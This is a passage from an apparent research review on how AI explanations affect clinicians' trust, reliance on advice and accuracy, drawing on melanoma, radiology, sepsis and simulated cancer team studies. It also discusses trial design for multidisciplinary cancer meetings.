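Interviews help designers choose which explanations to build. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of professionals who treat heart disease, eight interviewees said they wanted several kinds of explanation together. Their answers don't show whether any of those explanations would change a treatment decision.

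Vignette experiments are much better for isolating an explanation's effect, because researchers can show everyone the same written case and vary only what the tool displays. In many of them, participants answer, see the advice and then answer again. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) did this in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, with 32 doctors and the records of 59 critically ill patients. However, people sometimes change an answer just because they are asked twice, so participants in the arm without AI should also get a second chance to answer.

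Before-and-after studies, including one of Watson for Oncology, are easier to run in a working hospital. *Quality and efficacy of Multidisciplinary Team (MDT) quality assessment tools* (Brown, Bekker and Young, 2022) describes one in which a urology team began using a discussion checklist. The share of cases in which the team reached a decision rose from 82.2% to 92.7%. But the team also received training and written guidance, and there was no comparison team, so the checklist may have caused little of the increase. Similarly, a hospital that introduces an AI tool may also tidy up its case summaries, which would make it hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

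Cluster-randomised trials randomly assign whole teams or clinics to an arm. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes COGENT, a trial of software that showed guidelines to English general practitioners. Each practice received the software for either asthma or angina and served as a comparison for the other condition, so every practice knew it was trying something new. The software had no significant effect, and doctors rarely used it. A trial of explanations should therefore record whether anyone opened or read them, because otherwise a null result could simply mean that nobody did.

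### Order, memory and being watched

In a crossover trial, a team might do better in its second session because it has had practice. Researchers can balance this by having half the teams start with each condition. Panigutti and colleagues varied the order in this way and used two similar patients.

Balancing the order of the two conditions doesn't remove what an explanation has taught people. If a team learns from an explanation that a model ignores frailty, the team will still know that when it later sees the model's output alone. The difference between the conditions will then look smaller than it is. It is safer to give some teams the explanation throughout and others never.

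Clinicians may also remember a patient and what they decided last time. In a study of simulated bowel cancer meetings, *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support*, Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using patients from another hospital and passing groups of cases between the teams, so that no team saw the same patient twice.

People often behave differently when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. A surgeon might invite the nurse to speak because a camera is in the room. Filming every arm in the same way makes the comparison fairer, but even teams in the arm without AI may be more careful than they would be at case 23 of 31 in an ordinary meeting.

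### When nobody knows the right treatment

Accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, and many treatment decisions don't have one that everyone accepts. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors who had the same information about simulated patients chose widely different first doses. Nagendran and colleagues instead measured how far advice moved doses from those chosen by doctors without advice. This shows how much the advice influenced doctors, but not whether it made the doses better or worse.

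An expert panel can decide in advance which treatments are acceptable. For the lung cancer study by Wang and colleagues, 20 senior doctors from six specialties wrote requirements for 40 cases without seeing the AI's answers. They allowed for more than one reasonable plan, and 101 of their 240 requirements applied only under certain conditions.

Turning such judgements into a score is harder. AI models did the scoring in that study, and their scores agreed fairly well with two surgeons' views of whether a plan was acceptable. But when the researchers deleted relevant content from 36 texts, the score fell for only 20 and rose for 15, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one plan is better than another.

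Checking decisions against guidelines is quicker than having a panel judge them, but this method counts every departure from the guidelines as an error. If a team spared Mrs Avery an operation because of her lungs and her wishes, its decision could be scored as wrong even though it was good care.

Researchers can use patients' outcomes to check predictions, such as whether a patient will live for two weeks. Outcomes are less useful for judging one patient's treatment, because nobody can see how she would have done on a different one. A large randomised trial can compare average outcomes between groups, though it may take years.

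Researchers can test over-reliance without knowing the best treatment, as long as the AI gives some advice that nearly every specialist would reject. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used six simulated patients with sepsis and labelled the AI's advice for them safe or unsafe. The cases were first tested on other doctors, whose agreement with the labels was 93%. A cancer study could test its cases on a panel of specialists in the same way and leave out any on which the panel was split.

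### Recording the discussion

The final plan doesn't show how a team reached it. The simplest way to find out is to ask each member for a private judgement after hearing the case, again after seeing the tool's output, and again after the discussion. Any change between the first two answers comes mostly from the tool, and any later change comes mostly from colleagues. Private answers also record the disagreement that, as the Australian survey found, many doctors never voice. Writing down an opinion may make people more willing to defend it, so participants in every arm of the study should do so.

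Researchers can use a recording to measure speaking time by specialty, list the treatment options and who raised each one, and count spoken objections. They can also note whether anyone checked a reason against the patient's records. In Mrs Avery's case, the oncologist's question about the date of the breathing test would be the important moment.

Several observation scales for cancer team meetings already exist. Brown and colleagues reviewed the main ones.

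| Scale | What it covers |
|---|---|
| MDT-MODe | The information presented, each specialty's contribution and whether the team reaches a decision |
| MODe-Lite | A shorter version of MDT-MODe, with six areas |
| MDT-OARS | 15 aspects of how the meeting works |
| MDT-MOT | Ten aspects, tested only on video recordings |
| ATLAS | How well the chair leads |
| TEAM | A 47-item questionnaire that members fill in themselves |

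MDT-MODe is the most widely tested tool for observing cancer team meetings. *Do multidisciplinary cancer care teams suffer decision-making fatigue* describes how an observer uses it to score six kinds of information from 1 to 5, including the patient's other illnesses and views on treatment. The observer also scores the contributions of the surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists, nurses and chair. The scores might show whether an AI explanation reduced discussion of what patients want or prompted the nurse to speak.

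Observers don't always agree on these scores. According to *Development and Validation of a Short Version of the Metric*, agreement in the first test of MDT-MODe ranged from 0.31 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Later studies mostly did better, with overall agreement above 0.70. *Multi-disciplinary team meetings for lung cancer in Norway and Denmark* used the same observer for all six teams, which kept the scorer constant but left no way to check the scores. *Team functioning across different tumour types*, a Swiss study, used pairs of observers, one with a clinical background and one without. This seems the better choice for a trial.

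The scales assess the process of the meeting. *Measuring the quality of MDT working* (Taylor, Atkins and colleagues, 2012), for instance, compared its criteria with what more than 2,000 team members thought made a team effective. None of the scales shows whether the treatment was right, so a team could score highly for a well-informed, inclusive discussion and still follow bad advice.

### Why the team is the unit of analysis

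The same chair, dominant surgeon and local habits can affect every case a team discusses. Ten decisions from one team therefore tell researchers less than ten decisions from ten teams. The intra-team correlation measures this as the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between teams. If it is 0.2 and each team discusses ten cases, the design effect is:

1 + (cases per team − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

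A trial with 24 teams would record 240 decisions, which carry about as much information as 86 independent ones (240 divided by 2.8). Treating all 240 as independent would make the margin of error look about 40% smaller than it is.

Adding cases per team helps little. If the 24 teams discussed 100 cases each, their 2,400 decisions would provide as much information as about 115 independent ones. Doubling the number of teams to 48 and keeping ten cases each would provide the equivalent of 171 independent decisions from only 480.

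Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, treated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. That threshold is sensible for clinicians who work alone, but a study of team meetings also needs enough teams, because 30 clinicians who meet in three teams provide discussions from only three teams.

These calculations apply when each team is in only one arm. If every team works under every condition, each team serves as its own comparison and the trial can be smaller, but what teams learn from an explanation carries over to the conditions that follow.

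### A trial that could isolate the explanation

The most practical trial would use simulated meetings and AI outputs that the researchers prepare in advance. Each team would discuss 15 anonymised patients from other hospitals, five without the tool and ten with it. Half of the teams would discuss the five cases without the tool first, and the other half would discuss them last. A computer would randomly assign each team to see either the output alone or the output with its explanation in all ten of its cases with the tool. The researchers would rotate the patients among the teams so that each patient was discussed without the tool, with the output alone, and with the output and its explanation.

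An independent panel would confirm beforehand that the tool's advice was acceptable in seven of the ten cases and clearly unacceptable in three. The bad advice should come from realistic faults, such as using an old test result or relying on a trial that excluded people of the patient's age. The explanation should be the one the software produces for that fault, because if researchers wrote a more revealing one, they would be testing their own writing.

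Both groups would have the same few minutes per patient, so reading the explanation would leave less time for discussion, as in a real meeting. Members would write down their private judgements, and observers would score recordings of the meetings. The people judging the final plans would not know which group each plan came from. The main result would be how often teams followed the unacceptable advice with and without the explanation, reported alongside how often they rejected good advice.

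Such a trial would have to be large. If teams follow bad advice 40% of the time without an explanation, researchers would need about 80 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%. With three bad-advice cases per team and a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same team, the design effect is 1.4, which raises the number to 112 decisions, or 38 teams in each group. Bräuner and colleagues had four teams in total. Giving each team more bad advice would reduce the number of teams needed, but teams might then stop taking the tool seriously.

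In hospitals that already use an AI tool, researchers could randomly assign teams to see or not see its explanations, then record which treatments patients received. They could not ethically give teams deliberately bad advice about real patients.

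## How explanations change individual clinicians' trust and reliance

Most experiments on AI explanations concern diagnosis. Clinicians in these experiments often say an explanation makes them trust a tool more. Their decisions improve less often, and much of any improvement may come from the tool's recommendation rather than the explanation.

### What the reviews count

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and excluded any with fewer than 30 clinicians, which kept out some of the weakest evidence. Thirteen of the studies measured how explanations affected performance, usually the share of correct diagnoses. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Of ten studies of trust and similar attitudes, four found an increase, three a decrease and three no effect.

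Ud Din and colleagues found more positive results in their review of 51 studies of medical images. Trust rose in 24 of 33 assessments, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. But about two-thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept the AI's mistakes, and two found that they did.

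Some of the 23 improvements are not clearly effects of explanations, because the reviewers also counted comparisons between explained AI and no AI. In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a heatmap also showed which parts of the scan had influenced that prediction. The review lists the whole six-point rise among the positive effects, but 5.2 points came with the prediction alone, and the remaining 0.8 could be chance, as the reviewers acknowledge later in the paper. When the heatmap led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

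The stronger studies in the review had less favorable results for heatmaps. In one, 45 emergency doctors used heatmaps during routine work to read chest X-rays for COVID-19 and did not change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer findings. The extra detail made the output harder to understand and lowered accuracy, while trust stayed about the same. Explanations that showed similar cases or counterfactuals did better than heatmaps, although the largest experiment on counterfactuals tested 118 non-experts.

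Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, reviewed ten studies of trust. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that the result depended on the explanation. These studies did not all measure the same thing. One used 13 radiologists' confidence in their readings of knee images as a sign of trust. In another, 70% of pathologists agreed when asked whether explanations had increased their trust, but a question worded that way encourages people to agree.

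### Why trust and accuracy come apart

An explanation can only improve a diagnosis that would otherwise have been wrong. If the clinician and the tool already agree, an explanation may lead the clinician to rate the tool as more trustworthy, but the diagnosis stays the same. If they disagree, greater trust makes the clinician more likely to switch to the tool's diagnosis, which helps when the tool is right and does harm when it is wrong.

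Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explanations led clinicians to accept more correct advice. In three others, explanations lowered performance when the AI was wrong because they led clinicians to accept its mistakes.

Lower trust can also be a good result. In two of the three studies where explanations reduced trust, they did so when the AI's advice was wrong. Both studies would count as failures if success meant higher trust. Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for "appropriate trust", where clinicians trust a tool only as far as it would improve on their own judgement.

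Asking clinicians whether an explanation helped them doesn't solve the problem, because they may overestimate how much they understood. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 27 eye specialists often did this when they looked at six kinds of AI output.

### One melanoma tool, two results

A German research group has twice tested explanations using versions of the same tool, which distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs of the skin. To build it, the researchers asked 14 dermatologists to mark 3,611 images with the features that supported each diagnosis, such as grey patterns or white lines. They then trained the software to find those features.

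*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI whose first version diagnosed melanoma whenever it found at least two melanoma features. The features shown on the screen were therefore the basis for its diagnosis, but a team cannot assume the same of a language model's written rationale.

The researchers asked 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, to diagnose the same small set of images three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation that named features in the image and outlined them.

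| | No AI | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The recommendation raised accuracy by about six percentage points. The explanation added 0.9 of a point, which could easily be chance.

The agreement figures suggest that the explanation added so little because agreement rose with the AI's wrong diagnoses as well as its right ones. The AI classified images as melanoma or mole and was right about 81% of the time. By a rough calculation, closer agreement with it would have produced about 1.5 more correct answers and 0.9 more mistakes per 100 images. However, the rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant.

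With explanations, the average trust rating rose from about 6.7 to just under 7 on a scale from 1 to 10, an increase of about 3%. The paper reports an increase of 17.5%, which makes the change sound larger than it was. That figure seems to be an average of the percentage changes in individual ratings. By that method, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100% but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only 50%, so the average can be large even if the ratings as a whole have barely moved.

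The clinicians also trusted the AI about equally whether or not it was confident. The explanation signalled confidence by describing the evidence for each feature as strong or weaker, but the average trust rating was 6.95 when the AI was confident and 6.96 when it was not. Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses differed slightly more, at 7.82 and 7.69. This is a bad sign for tools that rely on clinicians noticing such signals, like the Southampton tool, which uses traffic-light colours for uncertain predictions. Colours may be harder to overlook than a change of wording, but that needs testing.

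Clinicians' trust depended far more on whether the AI agreed with them. They rated their trust at 7.55 on average when its diagnosis matched their own and 4.80 when it did not. If a doctor trusts a tool mainly because it agrees with her, it will do little to correct her mistakes.

The second experiment had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images each, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and later with an explanation as well. Among 76 dermatologists, average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The researchers did not measure trust.

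Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why accuracy improved this time. The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, whereas those in the earlier study also rated their confidence and trust. The newer AI was more accurate (86.5% against 81%), and it showed only its most confident explanation, while the earlier one also showed less confident ones. If showing fewer explanations improved accuracy, designers of tools for busy cancer teams should do the same. But these changes were all made at once, so the studies can't show which of them improved accuracy.

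The two studies may not really differ in how much the explanation helped. It added 0.9 points in one and 2.8 in the other, and judging by the reported p-values, that gap could well be due to chance. The results are compatible with a small benefit in both.

These results could also reflect a practice effect. In both studies, everyone saw the AI's diagnosis alone first and later saw it with an explanation, on the same images. No group saw the unexplained version twice. Chanda and colleagues point out that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but the dermatologists could have become better at using the tool without remembering the images. Even a modest practice effect could account for 2.8 points.

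The researchers redesigned the newer tool to predict the diagnosis and the features separately, which let them train it on images that nobody had marked up. Its explanations may therefore not be faithful, because the features on the screen no longer had to be what produced the diagnosis. If the explanations did improve accuracy, they may have done so by drawing attention to useful parts of the image, whether or not they described the AI's reasoning.

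Eye tracking showed that dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, and that explanations increased the number in both cases. With the diagnosis alone, the average was 14.2 points when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With the explanation, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. A cancer team with three minutes per patient might benefit from opening the explanation only when the tool's recommendation differs from the team's own plan.

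### Reasons written by a language model

The way a language model explains its advice may affect whether doctors follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

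One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, each with a short justification. A third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought.

| Output | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
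| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Where the last column gives a range, the lower figure is for cases with a correct explanation and the higher figure is for cases with an incorrect one. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis, but this difference combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of a better recommendation. Asking the model to reason step by step made its diagnoses more accurate, so radiologists who simply copied the model would have scored five points higher with the reasoning than without it.

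When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the model was right, the group with the reasoning still did better. When they looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with five and 94.0% with the reasoning, and the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The researchers point out that this second analysis excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. Still, it is the study's closest approach to holding the recommendation constant, and it gives only weak support to the idea that reading the reasoning helped.

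According to the paper, step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice the model's mistakes. The figures for wrong diagnoses support this only in comparison with the list of five, because radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with no real explanation. The evidence is also limited, since the model's diagnosis was wrong in only four of the 20 cases in the group that saw the reasoning.

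The poor result for the list is more surprising, because doctors routinely draw up lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of alternatives. In a cancer meeting, a tool that ranked treatment options might have the same effect. For example, the Southampton model leaves out a full course of chemotherapy and radiotherapy without surgery. A team looking at probabilities for the other four plans might not notice.

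The radiologists found all three kinds of output about equally helpful, although accuracy differed between the groups. The model alone was more accurate than any group, so many of the radiologists must have overruled it when it was right.

### Advice that moves people without winning their trust

In the heart-attack experiment by Panigutti and colleagues, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction made people rely more on its advice but did not raise their stated trust. The explanation coloured the past illnesses that had counted most in the prediction, marked missing ones that would have changed it, and summarised both in words.

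When the AI gave only its prediction, 54% of participants asked for an explanation, but the explanation left most of them unsatisfied. One doctor complained that it put too much on the screen and slowed the decision. The explanation changed participants' estimates, but it did not make them more confident in those estimates or significantly more willing to use the tool. Participants who thought most highly of the explanation did report more trust in the tool, so a trust questionnaire may partly measure how much someone likes the display.

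This experiment is too small to settle much, and only five of the 28 participants were doctors. The AI's advice was always correct, so moving towards it could only help.

Doctors in one nurse's department were keen to send patients home, and she thought the tool could help nurses justify keeping a patient in hospital. The experiment did not test this use of explanations. In a cancer team, a junior member might similarly point to an explanation when disagreeing with a senior one.

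### Time, confidence and prior opinion

Factors other than the explanation also affect whether a clinician follows advice, and some may matter more. Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians' attitudes to AI before an experiment usually predicted how often they accepted its recommendations. In two studies, clinicians who were less sure of their own answer were more likely to switch to the AI's. In another study, clinicians agreed more often with advice that told them what to do than with advice that only described the patient's condition.

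Time pressure is especially relevant to cancer meetings. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone. With AI advice, they relied on the tool and did as well as people who had no time limit. This helps if the tool is usually right, but clinicians who rely on it because they have no time to think will probably not have time to check its reasons either.

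Nearly all of these experiments measured people's first encounters with a tool. Only one of the 45 studies looked at how clinicians' use of AI changed over time, and none gave them feedback on how well they were using it. A cancer team that saw the same kind of explanation every week might learn when to ignore it, or might stop reading it.

### From diagnosis to treatment

In the melanoma and radiology experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because each mole had been biopsied and each radiology case came with a published diagnosis. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 36 were about diagnosis and only three were about prescribing drugs.

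*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) explains that treatment decisions have distinctive features that affect how people use advice. The best choice is often unknown because the evidence is thin or experts disagree. There are usually more options than yes or no. A doctor can also start one treatment, see how the patient responds and then change it, so it is hard to say which decision led to the outcome.

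The accuracy results are therefore the hardest to apply to a cancer meeting. A dermatologist told that a mole has grey patterns can check the outlined area for them. In a treatment decision, an explanation can still help clinicians spot a wrong fact, such as Mrs Avery's out-of-date breathing test, but it is less useful for checking the conclusion.

The findings about trust probably carry over better to treatment decisions, since they don't depend on having a right answer. If dermatologists trust a tool more when it agrees with them, oncologists may well do the same. Oncologists would also have fewer chances to learn that their trust was misplaced, since no biopsy can show that a treatment was the wrong choice.

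Sivaraman and colleagues studied treatment advice directly, though in intensive care. They built a display for the AI Clinician, a model trained on data from past sepsis patients to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs meant to give the best chance of survival. It chooses from five dose levels for each treatment and can make a new recommendation every four hours. The researchers asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while using it to make decisions about real past cases.

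Explanations made the clinicians rate the AI as more useful and feel more confident in their own decisions, but did not noticeably change how often those decisions matched the AI's recommendation. Nagendran and colleagues found similar results in a larger experiment on sepsis, where a dose recommendation influenced doctors about as much with an explanation as without one.

But counting matches leaves out much of what the clinicians did. Sivaraman and colleagues identified four patterns of behaviour. In the table's invented examples, a tool has recommended chemotherapy and radiotherapy without surgery for Mrs Avery.

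| Pattern | What the clinician does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Is never influenced by the recommendation | Keeps to the original plan for surgery, as with every other patient |
| Negotiate | Follows some parts and changes or delays others | Starts chemotherapy and radiotherapy, but leaves surgery open until the breathing test is back |
| Consider | Accepts or rejects each recommendation as a whole | Adopts the tool's plan for her, but rejects its plan for the next patient |
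| Rely | Accepts at least part of every recommendation | Drops the surgery because the tool did not recommend it, and follows its advice in other cases too |

The study included only 24 clinicians, all from another field, so it can't show how common each pattern would be among cancer specialists. But negotiation seems likely in cancer care, because a treatment plan has many parts. A team can accept a tool's choice of drug and reject the dose, or agree to an operation and postpone it. A researcher who recorded only whether the final plan matched the tool's would count both as rejections, and could conclude that an explanation had no effect when it had changed part of the plan.

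### When cancer prescribers see the reasons

The most relevant studies of individual cancer prescribers are two by Naiseh and colleagues, both summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues. In the earlier study, Naiseh's team interviewed 16 doctors and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs and showed them explanations of five types: the reasons for an individual recommendation, the model's general logic, its confidence, similar cases, and changes that would have altered the result.

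The prescribers generally liked the idea of explanations but doubted the AI's accuracy. Some skipped the explanation because it slowed them down or they found it too complex, redundant or irrelevant. Others read it but misunderstood it, or searched it for support for what they already thought. The interviews identified these errors but did not compare decisions made with and without explanations, so they cannot establish how often explanations fail.

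The later study did make that comparison, with 41 practitioners and chemotherapy recommendations. The practitioners were more inclined to accept a recommendation when it came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. Explanations that used similar cases or counterfactuals were the easiest to understand, but practitioners did not think a tool that used them was more competent.

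This study is the most direct evidence on explanations for cancer treatment, because it compares explained with unexplained advice on a choice that cancer doctors actually make. It suggests that explanations increase reliance without making it more selective, which is discouraging. The evidence is limited, though, because the study measured trust by asking people about it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues judged every study in their review to have at least a moderate risk of bias.

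Several of the prescribers said they would be reluctant to use the tool at all because some of its explanations took so much effort to follow. Naiseh and colleagues also report that "long and redundant explanations make participants skip them." Their suggested remedies include asking prescribers to confirm a decision before it takes effect and showing them alternatives that challenge their habits. Both would deliberately slow prescribers down, which is easier to arrange for one person working alone than for a team with 31 patients to discuss.

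### What expertise changes

AI tends to influence experts less than it does other clinicians. In four of the five studies of attitudes that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful. In five of the ten studies of behaviour, they agreed with its recommendations less often, and expertise made no clear difference in the other five. In two studies, experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

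This caution doesn't always lead to better results. AI assistance helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. Even a mediocre tool can help someone who is often wrong, and help them a lot, whereas someone who is usually right has little to gain from advice and risks being misled by it. These studies mostly concern AI assistance as a whole, so they describe the effect of the recommendation more than that of the explanation.

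The evidence on explanations themselves is more contradictory. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment in which 106 radiologists and 117 emergency and internal medicine doctors read chest X-rays with AI advice. When the image was marked to show what the advice referred to, the non-radiologists were more accurate, but the radiologists were not significantly helped. Neither group's trust changed much.

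In the 2024 melanoma study, by contrast, clinicians with the most experience examining magnified skin images gained slightly more from explanations. Those who rarely did such examinations had the highest accuracy with the AI's diagnosis alone, and lost the most when Chanda and colleagues added explanations. The 2025 study found no link with experience, perhaps because it measured experience by years in dermatology, not by how often clinicians did these examinations.

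The kind of explanation may account for some of this. A mark on an X-ray shows a non-specialist where to look, but a radiologist would probably have looked there anyway. A phrase such as "pseudopods at the lesion margin" is useful only to someone who knows what pseudopods look like and how much they matter. Clinicians who know less can generally gain more from a good recommendation, but they are less able to judge the reasons for it.

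After seeing Watson for Oncology's output, breast cancer specialists changed 6.4% of their breast cancer treatment choices, while oncologists who specialised in other solid tumours changed 39.0%. These figures measure the tool's overall influence, so they can't show how much of it came from any supporting evidence the doctors read. They also don't show whether the non-specialists were correcting mistakes or deferring to the tool too easily.

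Each member of a cancer team specialises in some parts of a case and not others. The surgeon who would be hard to sway about Mrs Avery's operation may accept a tool's advice on her radiotherapy without question, and the oncologist may do the reverse. Experiments on individuals can estimate how much the tool would sway each one's decision alone, but in a meeting they can also ask each other whether its reasons make sense.

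## What happened when cancer teams used a model in simulated meetings

Few researchers have given a whole cancer team a tool and recorded how the team used it. For bowel cancer, the review *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* calls prospective evaluation of this kind "very limited". The most detailed example is AID-SIM-2, a simulation study that Bräuner and colleagues published in July 2026. Four bowel cancer teams in Denmark and Norway discussed the same 24 patients, sometimes with a risk model and sometimes without.

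The model gave no reasons for its output, so the study can't measure what an explanation adds. But it does show how teams handle a largely unexplained label and what they then want to know about it.

### Sixteen meetings

The model, AID-SURG, estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of planned bowel cancer surgery. It then puts the patient in one of four groups: A (under 1%), B (1% to 5%), C (5% to 15%) or D (over 15%). Each group comes with a care bundle, a set of measures to get the patient fitter before surgery (prehabilitation) and to support recovery afterwards.

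Some evidence suggests that the bundles work. The bowel cancer review describes a Danish hospital study in which 19.1% of patients treated this way had severe complications, compared with 28.0% of those who had standard care. The study was not randomised, and it looked at how to prepare patients for an operation, not whether the model helps teams decide who should have one.

Bräuner and colleagues combined the model with MDT+, a display that always shows information such as blood results and other illnesses in the same place on the screen. The study had four conditions: ordinary written notes, notes with the model's risk group, the display alone, and the display with the risk group.

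Each team held one meeting under each condition and discussed six patients at each, for a total of 16 meetings and 96 decisions. All four teams discussed every patient, each under a different condition. Two-thirds of the patients were in groups C and D, so the cases were harder than those on a normal list. All 24 patients had actually had surgery at least a year earlier.

The teams met in their usual rooms. The 28 clinicians who took part were 19 surgeons, three oncologists, three radiologists, two pathologists and a nuclear medicine specialist. The paper lists no nurses. In five meetings, a member of the research team played the part of a missing specialist.

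### How often the teams agreed with the model

For each patient, the team recommended a treatment and chose a risk group. If the model's group had a strong pull, the teams should have matched it more often when they could see it. Bräuner and colleagues did not publish that comparison, but they did publish a table of all 96 decisions. Counting the matches in it gives these figures:

| | Model's group hidden | Model's group shown |
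|---|---|---|
| Written notes | 21 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| MDT+ display | 20 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Total | 41 of 48 (85%) | 36 of 48 (75%) |

The teams matched the model slightly less often when they could see its answer. These numbers are far too small to show that seeing the answer caused the difference. Even if all the decisions were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about three times in ten if the model had no effect. The decisions were not independent, and two of the 16 meetings produced seven of the 19 mismatches.

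The order of the meetings is another problem. The paper numbers the conditions one to four, so every team apparently began with plain notes and finished with the display and the model together. In the third meeting, the teams again worked without seeing the model's classifications, but they had already seen how it classified six patients.

The teams probably did not simply copy the model, because they chose a different group in a quarter of the cases where they could see its answer. Their choice was never more than one step from the model's. They may have felt freer to disagree than they would in a real meeting, since their decisions would not affect any patient.

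Bräuner and colleagues instead compared the overall share of patients in each group and found that the teams and the model were similar. That comparison hides some of the disagreement because the teams moved seven patients up a group and 12 down, and these moves partly cancel out in the totals. The published percentages also don't quite match the table, which has 39% of the teams' choices in group C rather than 34%.

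The treatments varied more than the risk groups did, and some of that variation clearly came from the hospitals. For Patient 13, the two teams using written notes recommended surgery and the two using MDT+ recommended immunotherapy (drugs that help the immune system attack the cancer). The hospitals split the same way on Patient 15, although the conditions had changed, so the display alone doesn't explain the split. All four teams agreed that both patients belonged in risk group C, but the model gave no guidance on which treatment to choose.

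### The bleeding patient

In one case in the study, a team changed its mind. The patient was a woman with a continuously bleeding tumour in the caecum, the first part of the large bowel. Even after repeated transfusions, her haemoglobin was 4.3 mmol/L, or about 7 g/dL, while a healthy woman has at least 12 g/dL. She also had several other illnesses and was in poor physical condition.

Because the patient was in group D, many team members questioned whether she should have surgery at all. Then one surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" Most of the team came to think that removing the tumour might improve both her quality of life and her chances of survival.

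The D label may well have been accurate. A woman this ill could easily have a risk above 15% of dying within a year of surgery, which is higher than the risk for most surgical patients. But to decide whether to operate, the team also needed to compare that with her risk without surgery. The model can't estimate that, because its developers built it from the records of 18,403 patients who all had operations. For someone who is steadily losing blood, the risk of leaving the tumour in place could be much higher.

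The developers intended the first in-house version of the tool to support the choice of treatment strategy but not the decision whether to operate, according to internal hospital documents that Clinch and Ebbesen drew on for their master's thesis, *Exploring Colorectal Cancer Surgeons Experience of Their Interactions with an Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the simulated meeting, however, a label meant to show how much preparation a patient needed was used as an argument against operating on her.

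The surgeon who objected connected facts that the model had treated separately, without adding any new ones. The bleeding tumour was the likely cause of the woman's anaemia, and the anaemia probably explained much of her poor condition, so surgery would treat part of what made it risky. The surgeon also had to be willing to interrupt, which Mrs Avery's nurse was not.

The model may not have influenced this case. Bräuner and colleagues discuss it as an example of the model missing a clinical pattern, but they don't state which condition the team was working under. One of the surgeon's colleagues remembered the remark as coming in "the first simulation", when the teams did not see the model's output. If the colleague meant this literally, the team assigned the patient to group D itself, and the case shows the influence of a risk category rather than of an AI tool.

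We also can't tell whether the team reached the right answer, because the paper doesn't report how the real patient fared after surgery, which all 24 patients had. Many of the team doubted surgery because of a single letter, and most of them returned to it because of a single exclamation. Neither is a reassuring basis for a treatment decision.

### Would a list of risk factors have helped?

Some clinicians in the study wanted to see which factors had put a patient in a risk group. One said the team could then separate factors it might correct, such as anaemia or low weight, from those it could not, such as age.

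For the bleeding patient, a feature attribution list would probably have had low haemoglobin and poor physical condition near the top. Someone who saw this might have asked why the haemoglobin was low, and the answer was the tumour. The list might have especially helped a quieter team member, who could have pointed to a line on the screen instead of contradicting colleagues.

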